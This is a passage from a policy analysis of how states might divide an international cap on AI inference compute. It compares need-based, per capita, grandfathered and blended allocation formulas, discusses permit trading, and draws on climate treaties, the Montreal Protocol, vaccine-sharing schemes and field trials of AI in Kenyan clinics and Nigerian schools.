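*Emissions sufficientarianism* defends a moral right to emit what basic needs require, and according to the paper, most climate ethicists accept some version of need-based emission shares. A 2007 Carnegie Council article argues instead that nobody should have a human right to pollute, even for subsistence. This objection is useful for AI because it separates a need from one way of meeting it. People have a strong claim to health care and schooling, but their claim to compute depends on whether it helps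 provide them. They have a claim to a nurse rather than a chatbot if the nurse would do more good.

Shue's argument also depended on poor people having no other source of energy. Clean energy has since become much cheaper, and *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* examines how far his distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions still justifies shielding the poor from the costs of climate policy. Few people depend on AI the way a family depends on cooking fuel. The case for setting shares by need is therefore probably strongest where people have no good alternative to AI.

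### From a threshold to national obligations

Shue's distinction doesn't produce a number for each country. *Greenhouse Development Rights* (Baer, Fieldman and colleagues, 2008) proposes a way to calculate one, which exempts all income and emissions below a "development threshold". A country's obligation to pay for climate policy then depends on its people's income above the threshold (capacity) and their emissions above it (responsibility). The 2008 version set the threshold at $7,500 per person per year, adjusted for purchasing power, which is somewhat above a bare poverty line.

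The calculation adds up each person's income above the $7,500 threshold instead of using the national average. Suppose nine people in a country of ten earn $3,000 and one earns $40,000. Average income is only $6,700, but the rich person has $32,500 above the threshold, so the country has some capacity to pay. A country where all ten people earn $6,700 has none. Poor countries with a wealthy elite therefore owe something.

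For AI, the threshold could be an amount of compute, such as one H100-equivalent per 1,000 people. If states had to cut the world's total from 44 million H100-equivalents to 40 million, and shared the cut in proportion to their use above this threshold, the United States would bear about 83% of the cut. It would lose 10.5% of its compute, compared with 9% under grandfathering. India and sub-Saharan Africa, both below the threshold, would cut nothing. If they later grew to reach it, they would need another 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the United States would lose about 15% of its compute.

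The United States would still have about two-thirds of the cap. A threshold protects a minimum for the poor but leaves the rest of the cap divided much as it is today.

### A simple need index

A stronger version of the rule would set every state's whole share by need:

state's share = (state's population × its need score) ÷ the sum of population × need score for all states

If every state had the same score, this would be the same as the equal per capita rule. The table compares three ways of scoring need. For demand, it reuses the shares of economic output at market exchange rates. For unmet basic needs, the score is average world income divided by the group's average income, at purchasing power parity. For lack of alternatives, the score is the percentage by which a group's number of doctors falls short of a benchmark, first two per 1,000 people and then four.

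The approximate number of doctors per 1,000 people is 0.25 in sub-Saharan Africa, 0.7 in India, 1.9 in the rest of the world, 2.5 in China, 2.8 in the Gulf states, 3.6 in the United States and 4.3 in the European Union.

| Group | Demand (%) | Low income (%) | Fewer than 2 doctors per 1,000 (%) | Fewer than 4 doctors per 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| China | 16.6 | 8.9 | 0 | 11.4 |
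| European Union | 18.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 3.5 | 22.2 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
| Gulf states | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.7 | 42.9 | 50.1 | 25.6 |
| Rest of the world | 32.1 | 23.9 | 7.2 | 36.1 |

Sub-Saharan Africa's share ranges from under 2% to 50%, depending on how need is measured. Even if negotiators agreed to measure need by counting doctors, doubling the benchmark would halve the region's share and raise China's allocation from zero to more than four million permits under a cap of 40 million.

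Averages distort the results too. The rest of the world averages almost two doctors per 1,000 people, so it gets a small share when the benchmark is two. Indonesia is in that group but has only about 0.7. If the index scored Indonesia separately, its population multiplied by its score would exceed the figure for the whole group. A real index would have to score each country, and perhaps each region within large countries.

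The scale of the score matters as much as the indicator. With the low-income score, one person in sub-Saharan Africa counts as much as 16 Americans. If scores ran only from 1 to 2, the region could get at most 27% of the cap instead of 43%. No obvious fact settles whether the neediest person should count 2 or 16 times as much as the least needy.

### Who would keep the score?

Governments would have strong reasons to argue over definitions. India's health ministry includes practitioners of traditional medicine when it reports the country's supply of doctors, which gives about 1.2 per 1,000 people instead of 0.7. At present the higher figure makes the health system look better. Under an index with a benchmark of two doctors per 1,000 people, India would receive about 4.5 million fewer permits by reporting it, so the ministry might well stop counting those practitioners as doctors.

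A regularly updated index could also penalize progress. If India trained enough doctors to go from 0.7 to 1 per 1,000 people, it would lose about 2.5 million permits, worth roughly $65 billion a year in scarcity rent at the earlier prices. Governments might delay reporting new doctors, though few would deliberately keep their people short of them. Holding the scores constant for five or ten years would weaken the incentive, but the shares would then lag behind changes in need.

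Missing data is a more ordinary problem. Many poor countries go years between household surveys, and countries at war may have no usable figures, so the index would be least reliable where need is greatest. Statisticians can fill gaps with estimates from similar countries, but a government would reasonably challenge an estimate that came out low, as would its neighbors if it came out high.

The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) already collect most of the relevant figures and could run the calculation. But choosing an indicator, a benchmark and a scale is a political decision. Governments that know the likely results will favor indicators that suit them, much as the designers of the IMF's first formula chose variables that would produce the shares already agreed.

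### Can AI meet these needs?

A need-based claim to compute depends on evidence that compute helps. One of the largest studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each step and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to read red alerts but still make every decision.

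Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which visits had used AI then rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

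The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Still, the random assignment and blind ratings make the reduction in errors fairly convincing.

The evidence on schooling includes a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). First-year senior secondary pupils volunteered, and a lottery decided which of them could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a shared computer, with a teacher guiding them, and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

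Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test and 0.23 higher on its English questions. They also scored 0.21 higher on the ordinary year-end English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the gains equal 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, and a World Bank team has since reproduced the calculations. But the lottery winners also got up to 18 hours of extra supervised English practice, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gains. Better-off pupils and those with higher earlier grades gained most, which is a problem for a program meant to serve need.

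Other trials have had similar results. De Simone and colleagues describe one in Ghana in which pupils who used an AI math tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations. However, researchers found in Türkiye that chatbots could harm learning when pupils relied on them too much. Prompts that made the model act as a tutor gave better results.

Newer work is adapting models to local conditions, but not all of it has reached patients. For *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Llama on questions from Nigeria. Two Nigerian physicians rated answers to 200 questions, and the maternal health version scored 4.9% higher overall than the original model. The study did not include a field trial.

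Compute was not the main obstacle in either of the two large trials. Korom and colleagues say that putting models to use is now harder than improving them, and the benefits at Penda grew only after managers started coaching staff. Penda already had electronic records at every clinic. The Nigerian team had to choose schools with computer labs, and power cuts and lost internet connections still disrupted its sessions. A larger quota wouldn't solve any of these problems by itself.

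### How much compute would basic services take?

A rough estimate suggests that basic services would need little compute. Penda's tool makes about 8,000 model calls a day for roughly 1,000 visits. If each call processes 5,000 tokens, mostly the patient's record and clinical guidelines, and the model has 200 billion parameters, the day's work comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. An H100 running at a fifth of its rated speed does slightly more than that in a day, so one H100-equivalent could support the whole clinic network.

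If everyone in sub-Saharan Africa visited a clinic four times a year and every visit used such a tool, the region would need about 14,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of the 80,000 it would get even under grandfathering.

Tutoring needs more compute. Suppose 300 million pupils in the region each used 100,000 tokens a week, which allows for the model reprocessing the conversation before every reply. Tutoring them would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents on average. If all the lessons fell within the same 30 hours of the week, the peak would be about 560,000.

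| | H100-equivalents | Share of a 40 million unit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics and tutoring, sub-Saharan Africa, average | 114,000 | 0.3% |
| Same services, sub-Saharan Africa, at peak | about 600,000 | 1.5% |
| Same services, whole Global South, average | about 460,000 | 1.1% |
| Same services, whole Global South, at peak | about 2.4 million | 6% |

The figures for the Global South are the African figures multiplied by four, to cover a population of more than five billion. The last row is probably too high, because peaks in different time zones would not fully coincide.

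The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Models that reason at length use many more tokens, and text in many African languages also takes many more. With ten times the tokens, average use across the Global South would be about 11% of the cap. But if a specialized model with 8 billion parameters were good enough, it would need a twenty-fifth of the computation. Penda cared more about quick answers than long reasoning, because advice had to arrive before the patient left.

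The low-income index would give sub-Saharan Africa 17 million permits, about 150 times what these services would use on average. The needs that are easiest to defend therefore support a guaranteed minimum within a wider formula, but not dividing the whole cap by an index.

Governments in the Global South could fairly object that such a minimum is too low. Their people would get tutors and medical checklists while richer countries used AI to run companies and develop drugs. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework protects a right to develop, not just to survive, and a country needs more than clinic software to develop. This is a good argument for a larger share, but it no longer depends much on measured need. A claim that includes a chance to become rich has no natural limit, and equal per capita shares are a simpler way to express it.

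### What other treaties have done about need

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a need provision can be simple. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main chemicals could delay its cuts by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, its use could not exceed that level. Officials needed only consumption and population figures to apply the rule, and did not have to measure poverty.

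Article 5 also recognizes that developing countries' ability to comply depends on money and technology from richer ones. A government that can't meet its obligations because that help is inadequate may notify the other members, who suspend the usual non-compliance procedure while they consider the case. The protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

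Governments still bargain over the amount of help. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that a technical panel estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the protocol's fund for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. Governments could likewise agree to less compute than experts estimate countries need.

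States can also keep favorable terms under the protocol long after they become rich. Its members later added HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, and gave some developing countries until 2028 to freeze their use. These countries include the rich Gulf states, partly because of their hot climates. An AI treaty would need a clear rule for when a state stops qualifying for favorable terms.

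Ozone is an imperfect parallel because every country was phasing out the chemicals that damaged it and had substitutes to switch to. Poor countries wanted more time to do this, whereas under a cap on inference they would want a growing amount of inference that other countries also wanted. Pandemic vaccines are a closer parallel. COVAX, the program that the WHO and its partners set up to share Covid-19 vaccines, planned to give participating countries doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people. It would consider which countries faced the greatest risk only after that.

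The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2020 that this treated countries identically when their needs differed. A country with few cases would get as many early doses per person as one where thousands were dying. Under their Fair Priority Model, doses would go first to where each could prevent the most years of lost life. Allocation would then also depend on poverty and economic damage, and finally on how fast the virus was spreading.

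Their model probably fits the purpose of a vaccine better than the 20% target does, but it needed forecasts of a fast-changing epidemic, while the target needed only a population table. Illiteracy and shortages of doctors change much more slowly, so need would be easier to measure when dividing AI inference. Supply mattered more than either formula. Rich countries bought much of the early production directly, and COVAX, which had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, delivered its billionth only in January 2022.

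Governments tried to secure medical supplies for future pandemics through the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The agreement bases distribution on "public health risk and need" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), so need would determine who receives that fifth of production, while ordinary contracts would govern the remainder.

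None of this is in force. According to PAHO, the WHO's partner body in the Americas, the agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. On May 1, 2026, negotiators agreed that they needed more time, and they now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair described considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)).

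The dispute is about what poor countries get in return for cooperating. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that African governments insist that access to pathogen samples and a share of the benefits are inseparable. Indonesia, speaking for a wider group, said that no country wants to depend on charity. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that samples give poor countries much leverage, because manufacturers can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Love would enforce the obligation to share benefits when governments authorize and buy the manufacturers' products.

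A cap on inference would offer a similar point of control. An international agency that issued the permits could set aside two million permits for basic services before distributing the other 38 million, and no company would have to donate anything.

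## Does the formula matter if shares can be traded?

A state that received more permits than it could use could sell the rest to a state with more chips than permits. India might sell to American cloud providers, for example. Their machines would keep running, and India would earn money from permits it couldn't yet use. If states could trade freely, the formula that set their shares might have little effect on where AI ran.

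In economic theory, pollution permits traded in a competitive market end up with the users who value them most, whoever receives them first. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and credit the rigorous proof to Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*.

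### Who uses the permits and who gets the money

Suppose an American firm can earn $1.50 an hour from a permit after paying for the chip and its power, and an Indian firm can earn 50 cents. If the Indian government holds it, the government can sell the permit to the American firm for, say, $1 an hour, and both gain. If the American firm already holds the permit, nobody in India will offer enough to buy it. The American firm uses the permit either way, but in the first case India is $1 an hour richer.

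Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, get the same result in a model of a single AI company. Computing more improves the company's AI, but each extra operation helps less than the last. Each operation costs *a* to run, permits trade at a price of *b*, and the company receives *F* permits free. Its best choices are:

operations used = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

permits sold = F − operations used

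The constant *k* describes how quickly extra computing reduces the model's errors. The free allowance *F* affects only how many permits the company sells or buys. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company uses 5 units of computing, so it sells 3 permits if it gets 8 free and buys 3 if it gets 2. If it didn't need permits, it would use 10 units.

Large payments could still affect use somewhat, because a richer country buys more of most things, including AI. Under any formula, a bank could outbid a rural clinic. But if the clinic's government has received permits, it can keep some for the clinic or sell them and hire a nurse.

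### How large would the payments be?

Suppose the cap is 20 million H100-equivalents running all year. This is half the 40 million used in the earlier examples and would leave more than half of today's chips idle. One percentage point of the cap is then 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. A state that sells 15 points would earn about $26 billion a year if the scarcity rent were $1 per chip-hour, $6.6 billion if it were 25 cents, and $79 billion if it were the $3 used in the earlier examples. The rent would be zero if the cap were so loose that nobody needed more permits.

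At the earlier cost of $2 an hour to supply a chip, a rent of $1 means users pay $3. Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000, which accounts for about 86 cents of the $2 if the chip runs constantly for four years. Power, buildings, staff and interest make up the rest. A government that expected to collect the full $3 would expect three times its actual income.

The rent could be higher at first. Owners of idle chips would already have paid for the hardware, so they would bid for permits as long as users' payments covered the permit and the cost of running the chips. If running costs were 50 cents an hour, a permit could sell for $2.50, and 15 points would bring in $66 billion. As old chips wore out, companies would buy new ones only if they expected to recover the full $2 cost, so the permit price would fall back toward $1.

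The table shows estimates of who would pay whom at a rent of $1. The estimates assume that states count AI use by the user's country and that, after trading, each group's share of AI use matches its share of world output at market exchange rates. Positive figures are income from selling permits, and negative ones are payments for them.

| Group | Shares by present chip location ($ billion a year) | Equal per capita shares ($ billion a year) | Low-income index ($ billion a year) |
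|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +80 | −38 | −45 |
| China | −12 | +1 | −13 |
| European Union | −26 | −22 | −29 |
| India | −3 | +25 | +33 |
| Gulf states | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −3 | +24 | +72 |
| Rest of the world | −37 | +12 | −14 |

Americans use the same amount of AI in all three columns, but the choice between present shares and equal per capita shares is worth almost $120 billion a year to the United States. The first column is especially favorable because the United States receives permits for chips that serve foreigners, and the foreigners' governments must then buy permits for the same work. Under the GDP-weighted rule at market rates, nobody would need to trade, because the example assumes that use is proportional to output.

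Sub-Saharan Africa would receive $24 billion under equal shares, about 1.2% of its economic output. Its income under the low-income index would exceed 10% of output at a rent of $3, enough to change how much AI the region could afford. The paying states' legislatures might not approve such sums.

### Large buyers

Trading makes the final allocation independent of the formula only if no participant is large enough to move the price. Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) models a market in which one firm can. A large seller holds permits back to raise the price, while a large buyer buys fewer than it could use to keep the price low.

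Suppose sellers would offer four million permits at $1 an hour and proportionally fewer at lower prices. Suppose also that the value of an extra permit to buyers falls steadily from $2 for the first to $1 for the four-millionth. The table shows how the number of buyers changes the result.

| Buyers | Permits traded | Price per hour | Sellers' annual income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small buyers | 4 million | $1.00 | $35 billion |
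| Two equal buyers acting separately | 3.2 million | $0.80 | $22 billion |
| One buyer, or two acting together | 2.7 million | $0.67 | $16 billion |

A single large buyer stops buying early because each extra purchase raises the price of all the others. This cuts the sellers' income by more than half and leaves permits in countries that value them less.

Under equal per capita shares, the United States would be the main buyer, with the European Union second. China's share of the cap would roughly match its share of world output, so it might hardly need to trade at first. With the low-income index, or if Chinese demand grew quickly, the United States and China would both be large buyers and could save money by coordinating. Shares based on present use would make the United States by far the largest seller.

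Hahn and Stavins explain that such a market is efficient only if the large players start with as many permits as they will end up using. American negotiators could cite this to argue for a large American share, but a treaty could instead directly address the cause of the inefficiency, which is how a large buyer behaves. An agency could auction all the permits with a minimum price and pay each state in proportion to its share, so that the buyer couldn't bargain with poor governments one at a time.

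Some permit markets have another defense against large buyers, which is that firms can save permits for later years. Hahn and Stavins cite research finding that large buyers can't hold the price down in such a market, since they can't convincingly promise to keep their purchases low. An AI treaty could hardly allow much saving, because a state that left a million permits unused each year for three years could then run four million units in the fourth, which might be the kind of surge the cap was supposed to prevent.

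### Selling to a rival

A country selling AI permits might care a great deal who buys them, because the buyer could use the extra inference for cyberattacks or weapons design. It would have little reason to care who bought its carbon permits. India might refuse to sell AI permits to China at any price, and the United States might buy permits it didn't need so that China couldn't. Hahn and Stavins describe a commercial version of this, in which a dominant firm manipulates the permit market to raise its competitors' costs.

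The original formula matters most between states that won't trade with each other. If China received 10% of the cap and the United States and its allies refused to sell to it, China could buy only from the remaining states. The more permits the formula had given to the American side, the fewer China could buy beyond its 10%. China would therefore have good reason to insist on a large initial share, even if economists said that trade would correct any shortage.

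Export controls make this worse, because the United States could threaten to withhold chips. Suppose Brazil has a million spare permits, and Chinese companies offer $1.50 an hour for each while American companies offer $1. If Washington made access to chips conditional on selling to Americans, Brazil would lose about $4.4 billion a year by complying. A treaty could forbid such conditions, but they would be easy to hide in a wider trade deal.

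Some governments might not sell their permits. Hahn and Stavins point out that governments pursue goals other than keeping costs down, such as promoting domestic industry, and that permit holders may overvalue what they already have. A finance ministry might want to lease out idle permits while the defense ministry wanted to keep them in reserve. If many governments hoarded permits, the world would run less AI than the cap allowed.

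Buyers would also have to know that a permit was valid, since a government could sell its permits and secretly keep its own chips running. In the 1980s, some of the lead credits traded among American oil refineries turned out to be invalid. Hahn and Stavins report an estimate that the cost of checking sellers and their credits reduced the trading program's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 20%. Permits from countries with weak inspections would probably sell at a discount.

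### Evidence from earlier permit markets

Hahn and Stavins reviewed eight trading systems and found strong support for independence in four, including the American sulfur dioxide market once it had matured, and moderate support in two. One was too new to judge, and one did badly. The best evidence comes from Los Angeles, where regulators randomly assigned firms to one of two schedules for receiving permits. Researchers found no significant link between the permits firms first received and those they finally held. A study of Spanish firms in the European Union's carbon market found that free permits had no effect on production decisions.

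These successes involved companies trading under governments that could enforce the rules. The European market covered about 11,500 sites, and its largest participant received less than 6% of the permits. AI is far more concentrated, with five American companies holding about 71% of the world's compute. Its concentration is closer to that of the American market in ozone-damaging chemicals, where two producers made 75% of domestic output. Hahn and Stavins thought those two firms might have been able to distort the market but found no studies that had tested this.

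They gave the lowest rating to trading between governments under the Kyoto Protocol, the closest parallel to a market in national AI shares. Their reasons were mostly theoretical. Governments don't reliably minimize costs, and some are large enough to influence the price. An AI treaty could avoid part of the problem by letting governments pass permits to companies, which could then trade them across borders, as in Europe, though governments would still decide which foreign buyers were acceptable.

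Kyoto also shows the risk of giving some states more permits than they need. Russia and Ukraine received enough permits to emit as much each year from 2008 to 2012 as they had in 1990. But their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and emissions were about a third lower in Russia and more than half lower in Ukraine. That left them with spare permits for billions of tons of emissions, which critics called "hot air". A country that bought these permits could emit more without anyone else emitting less. Some buyers made the sellers promise to spend the money on cutting emissions. In 2012 the European Union, Japan and several other governments said they wouldn't buy the leftover permits.

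Spare AI permits would be less harmful if the cap were well below current use. With a cap of 20 million units, equal per capita shares and compute counted by location, states that couldn't trade would run only about 11 million units, because some would lack chips and others would lack permits. Trading would let them run all 20 million, which is a large increase but still within the limit that negotiators had judged acceptable.

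The Kyoto problem would return if negotiators enlarged the cap to win support. Suppose they raised it from 20 million to 24 million and gave the extra four million permits to states with few chips. Those states would sell most of them, probably to operators in the United States, and the world would run up to 20% more AI. The sellers would gain, but everyone would bear the added risk if 20 million had been the safe limit. It would be safer to pay poor states in cash or give them a larger share of the original cap.

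The European carbon market also started with too many permits, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. An AI treaty would need a body with similar authority to correct mistakes. If cuts to the cap required unanimous consent, the states selling surplus permits could block them.

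### Selling, leasing, hosting or taking payment in AI

A state could sell its share permanently. At a discount rate of 10%, an income of $26 billion a year forever is worth about $263 billion today. But nobody can predict AI demand decades ahead, and if the rent later rose to $3, the seller would have given up $79 billion a year. A government could also spend the money before an election and leave its successors with no permits. Poor countries with urgent debts would be most tempted to sell too early.

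A state that leased out its permits for a few years at a time would not lose them permanently, and it could refuse to renew if the other state became hostile. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that could run only a licensed amount of inference before needing new permission. Such chips could stop a tenant's machines when the lease ended. The main drawback is that companies would hesitate to build data centers if their permits might expire within a year, so they would pay more for longer leases.

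Another option is to host a foreign company's data center and supply the permits for it. The host could tax the center, sell it electricity and, in a crisis, seize it or cut off its power. But the host would have to find the electricity, and local people might get little of the computing. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that Microsoft and other large American cloud companies would get new chips first in the United Arab Emirates. Countries without reliable power could do worse. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht warns that the worst deals sell computing infrastructure to countries that can't run it.

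A state could also be paid in AI services rather than money. If a permit rents for $1 and a unit of service sells to users for $3, a fair exchange would be one unit of service for every three permits. A group of poor states that leased out 15 points, or three million permits, would be owed one million units of service. That is about twice the earlier rough estimate of what clinics and tutoring across the Global South would use on average. The provider would run these services on some of the leased permits and sell the rest of the capacity.

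This could help a country that has phones and clinics but few data centers, but it would also make the country dependent on the provider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists data theft and the withholding of the best models among the risks of relying on American or Chinese systems. A provider could meet a promise of one million units by running an old model, so the contract would have to specify quality as well as quantity. For most states, leases of a few years, paid mainly in cash, seem safer than a permanent sale or a deal for services alone.

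### Proposals to trade AI compute

Several recent proposals would create tradable permits for AI computing. Bornstein and Bedi's is the only one of the three below that covers inference alone. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies, and would give permits free to companies that use more than a set amount of computing. The number each company received would be:

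permits = company's computing output × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor

A company that used less energy per operation than the benchmark would have permits left to sell or save. Bornstein and Bedi argue that companies would move abroad if they had to buy their permits.

Their formula is weak as a cap because a company that runs more AI receives more permits, so the total grows with use unless regulators tighten the benchmark fast enough. Hahn and Stavins show that tying free permits to output subsidizes production, so the independence property no longer holds. The permits also measure power, so more efficient chips would allow more inference for the same number of permits. The formula may be reasonable for limiting emissions, but it would not reliably limit the number of AI agents running.

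Christoph would instead limit the compute for high-stakes training runs. Developers would trade permits, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same amount of compute. For example, a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 would need 20% fewer permits than one with a multiplier of 1. Christoph suggests spending auction revenue on audits, evaluation and other safety work in countries that lack them. States would share some of the money but wouldn't have national quotas.

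Plan A, a policy scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, comes closest to a division among states. Under it, countries cap their production of robots and AI compute, for both training and inference. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the scenario's rule that permits to build either one "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". The state pays the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Séb Krier objected that the plan "creates state-administered scarcity rents", according to the group's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The plan would create such rents, as would any binding cap with tradable permits.

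*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the Plan A scenario, quotes an American cap of five billion H100-equivalents in 2032, more than 100 times the world's present stock. Companies compete for permits under that cap. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists what most other countries receive instead for following the rules: data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI generates.

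The reviewer largely endorses the plan but expects the national caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, because no split between the United States and China is the obvious one. The reviewer expects the United States to reject robot caps based on existing numbers, and notes that equal per capita limits would reduce China's lead. For AI chips the positions would be reversed, since the United States leads and China would gain from per capita limits.

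## How can several rules be combined?

Every rule considered so far would be very hard on some group of states, so negotiators would probably mix rules. They could average the shares that two rules produce, move gradually from one rule to another, or guarantee every state a minimum before dividing the rest. They could also let each state claim what it thinks it deserves, then scale the claims down to fit the cap.

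### Weighted blends

The simplest mixture is a weighted average of two rules:

state's share = (1 − w) × present share + w × population share

The weight *w* runs from 0, which gives grandfathering, to 1, which gives the equal per capita rule. If *w* is 0.25, a state with 2% of the world's compute and 18% of its people gets 6% of the cap. A state with 70% of the compute and 4% of the people gets 53.5%.

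Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, used this formula to divide the carbon dioxide that the world could still emit. They thought neither extreme would work. With *w* at 1 and a warming limit of 2°C, North America would have had to cut its emissions by more than 15% a year, and with *w* at 0, poor countries would have had little room to develop. Halfway between, North America's required rate of cuts was about 30% higher than under grandfathering, while Africa's was about 70% lower. A blend could therefore greatly reduce the cuts required of poor regions while increasing those required of rich regions by a smaller proportion.

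The effect is even more lopsided for AI compute, because the poorest regions start with so little of it. The table shows two blends of present use and population, and a third that gives equal weight to present use, population and economic output at market exchange rates.

| Group | Present share (%) | w = 0.25 (%) | w = 0.5 (%) | Equal thirds, with output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
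| China | 10 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| European Union | 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| India | 2 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Gulf states | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Rest of the world | 10.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 27.3 |

With *w* at 0.25, the United States would lose about a quarter of its grandfathered allowance. India's would triple, and sub-Saharan Africa's would be 20 times as large. Under a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents, American operators would have to idle about 30% of their present chips or find foreign permits for them, compared with 9% under grandfathering.

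Whether a state would gain from a higher *w* depends only on whether its compute per person is below the world average. In Raupach and Davis's carbon figures, China was close enough to the average that the weight made little difference to its share. China's compute per person is well below average, so here it would gain from a higher weight, as would India and Africa. Of the seven groups, only the United States and the Gulf states would lose.

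Replacing present use with GDP in the blend also changes the shares more for compute than it did for carbon. Raupach and Davis found that replacing emissions with GDP in their formula had only a moderate effect, since rich countries tend to have high emissions too. But the European Union has 18% of the world's output and only about 3% of its AI compute. With *w* at 0.25, the replacement would raise the Union's share from 3.6% to 14.9% and lower the American share from 55% to 21%.

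### A weight that rises over time

States could also start near grandfathering and raise *w* each year. The best-known plan of this kind is Contraction and Convergence, which Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, developed for greenhouse gases in the 1990s. Under this plan, the world's total emissions shrink each year, and each country's share of them moves from its present level to its share of the world's population by an agreed date.

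A cap on inference might not shrink, but the convergence would work in the same way. If it takes *T* years and proceeds evenly, the weight in year *t* is:

w = t ÷ T, until w reaches 1

The plan attracted unusually broad support. The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, a dossier of endorsements, quotes Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, as saying she could not imagine emerging economies being allowed to emit more per person than industrial ones. It also reproduces a World Bank summary in which the final level, the path and the date are all negotiable. A government could therefore endorse the principle while hoping for a date so distant that little would change for decades.

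For poorer states, how soon their share rises can matter more than how high it ends up. The table shows sub-Saharan Africa's share on three paths. On two, it reaches an equal per capita share, after 10 years on one and 30 on the other. On the third, it closes only three-quarters of the gap between its present share and an equal one, but does so in 10 years.

| Path | Year 10 (%) | Year 20 (%) | Year 30 (%) | Average over 30 years (%) |
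|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality after 10 years | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| Full equality after 30 years | 5.3 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way after 10 years | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 9.8 |

Over 30 years, the region would get more permits from the quick path to a smaller share than from the slow path to full equality. The slow path's total would not catch up until about year 45, and few people would expect an AI treaty signed now to last that long unchanged. Under a cap of 40 million and a scarcity rent of $1 an hour, waiting 30 years for full equality instead of 10 would cost the region about $540 billion.

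In *Allocating a 2 °C cumulative carbon budget to countries*, Gignac and Matthews (2015) found a similar problem when they applied Contraction and Convergence to a budget of 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide. Moving the convergence date from 2035 to 2050 gave developed countries and China 15% more on average. The world would have used two-thirds of the budget by 2035 and close to 90% by 2050, so countries would reach equal emissions per person when little of the budget was left.

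Permits for inference would be renewed every year, so latecomers would not find the cap used up. But a temporary cap could put them at much the same disadvantage by expiring before convergence was complete. Suppose a cap lasted ten years, while researchers worked on making AI safer. If convergence took 20 years, sub-Saharan Africa would average 4% of the cap over the treaty's life and never get more than about 8%. If it took five years, the region would average almost 12%.

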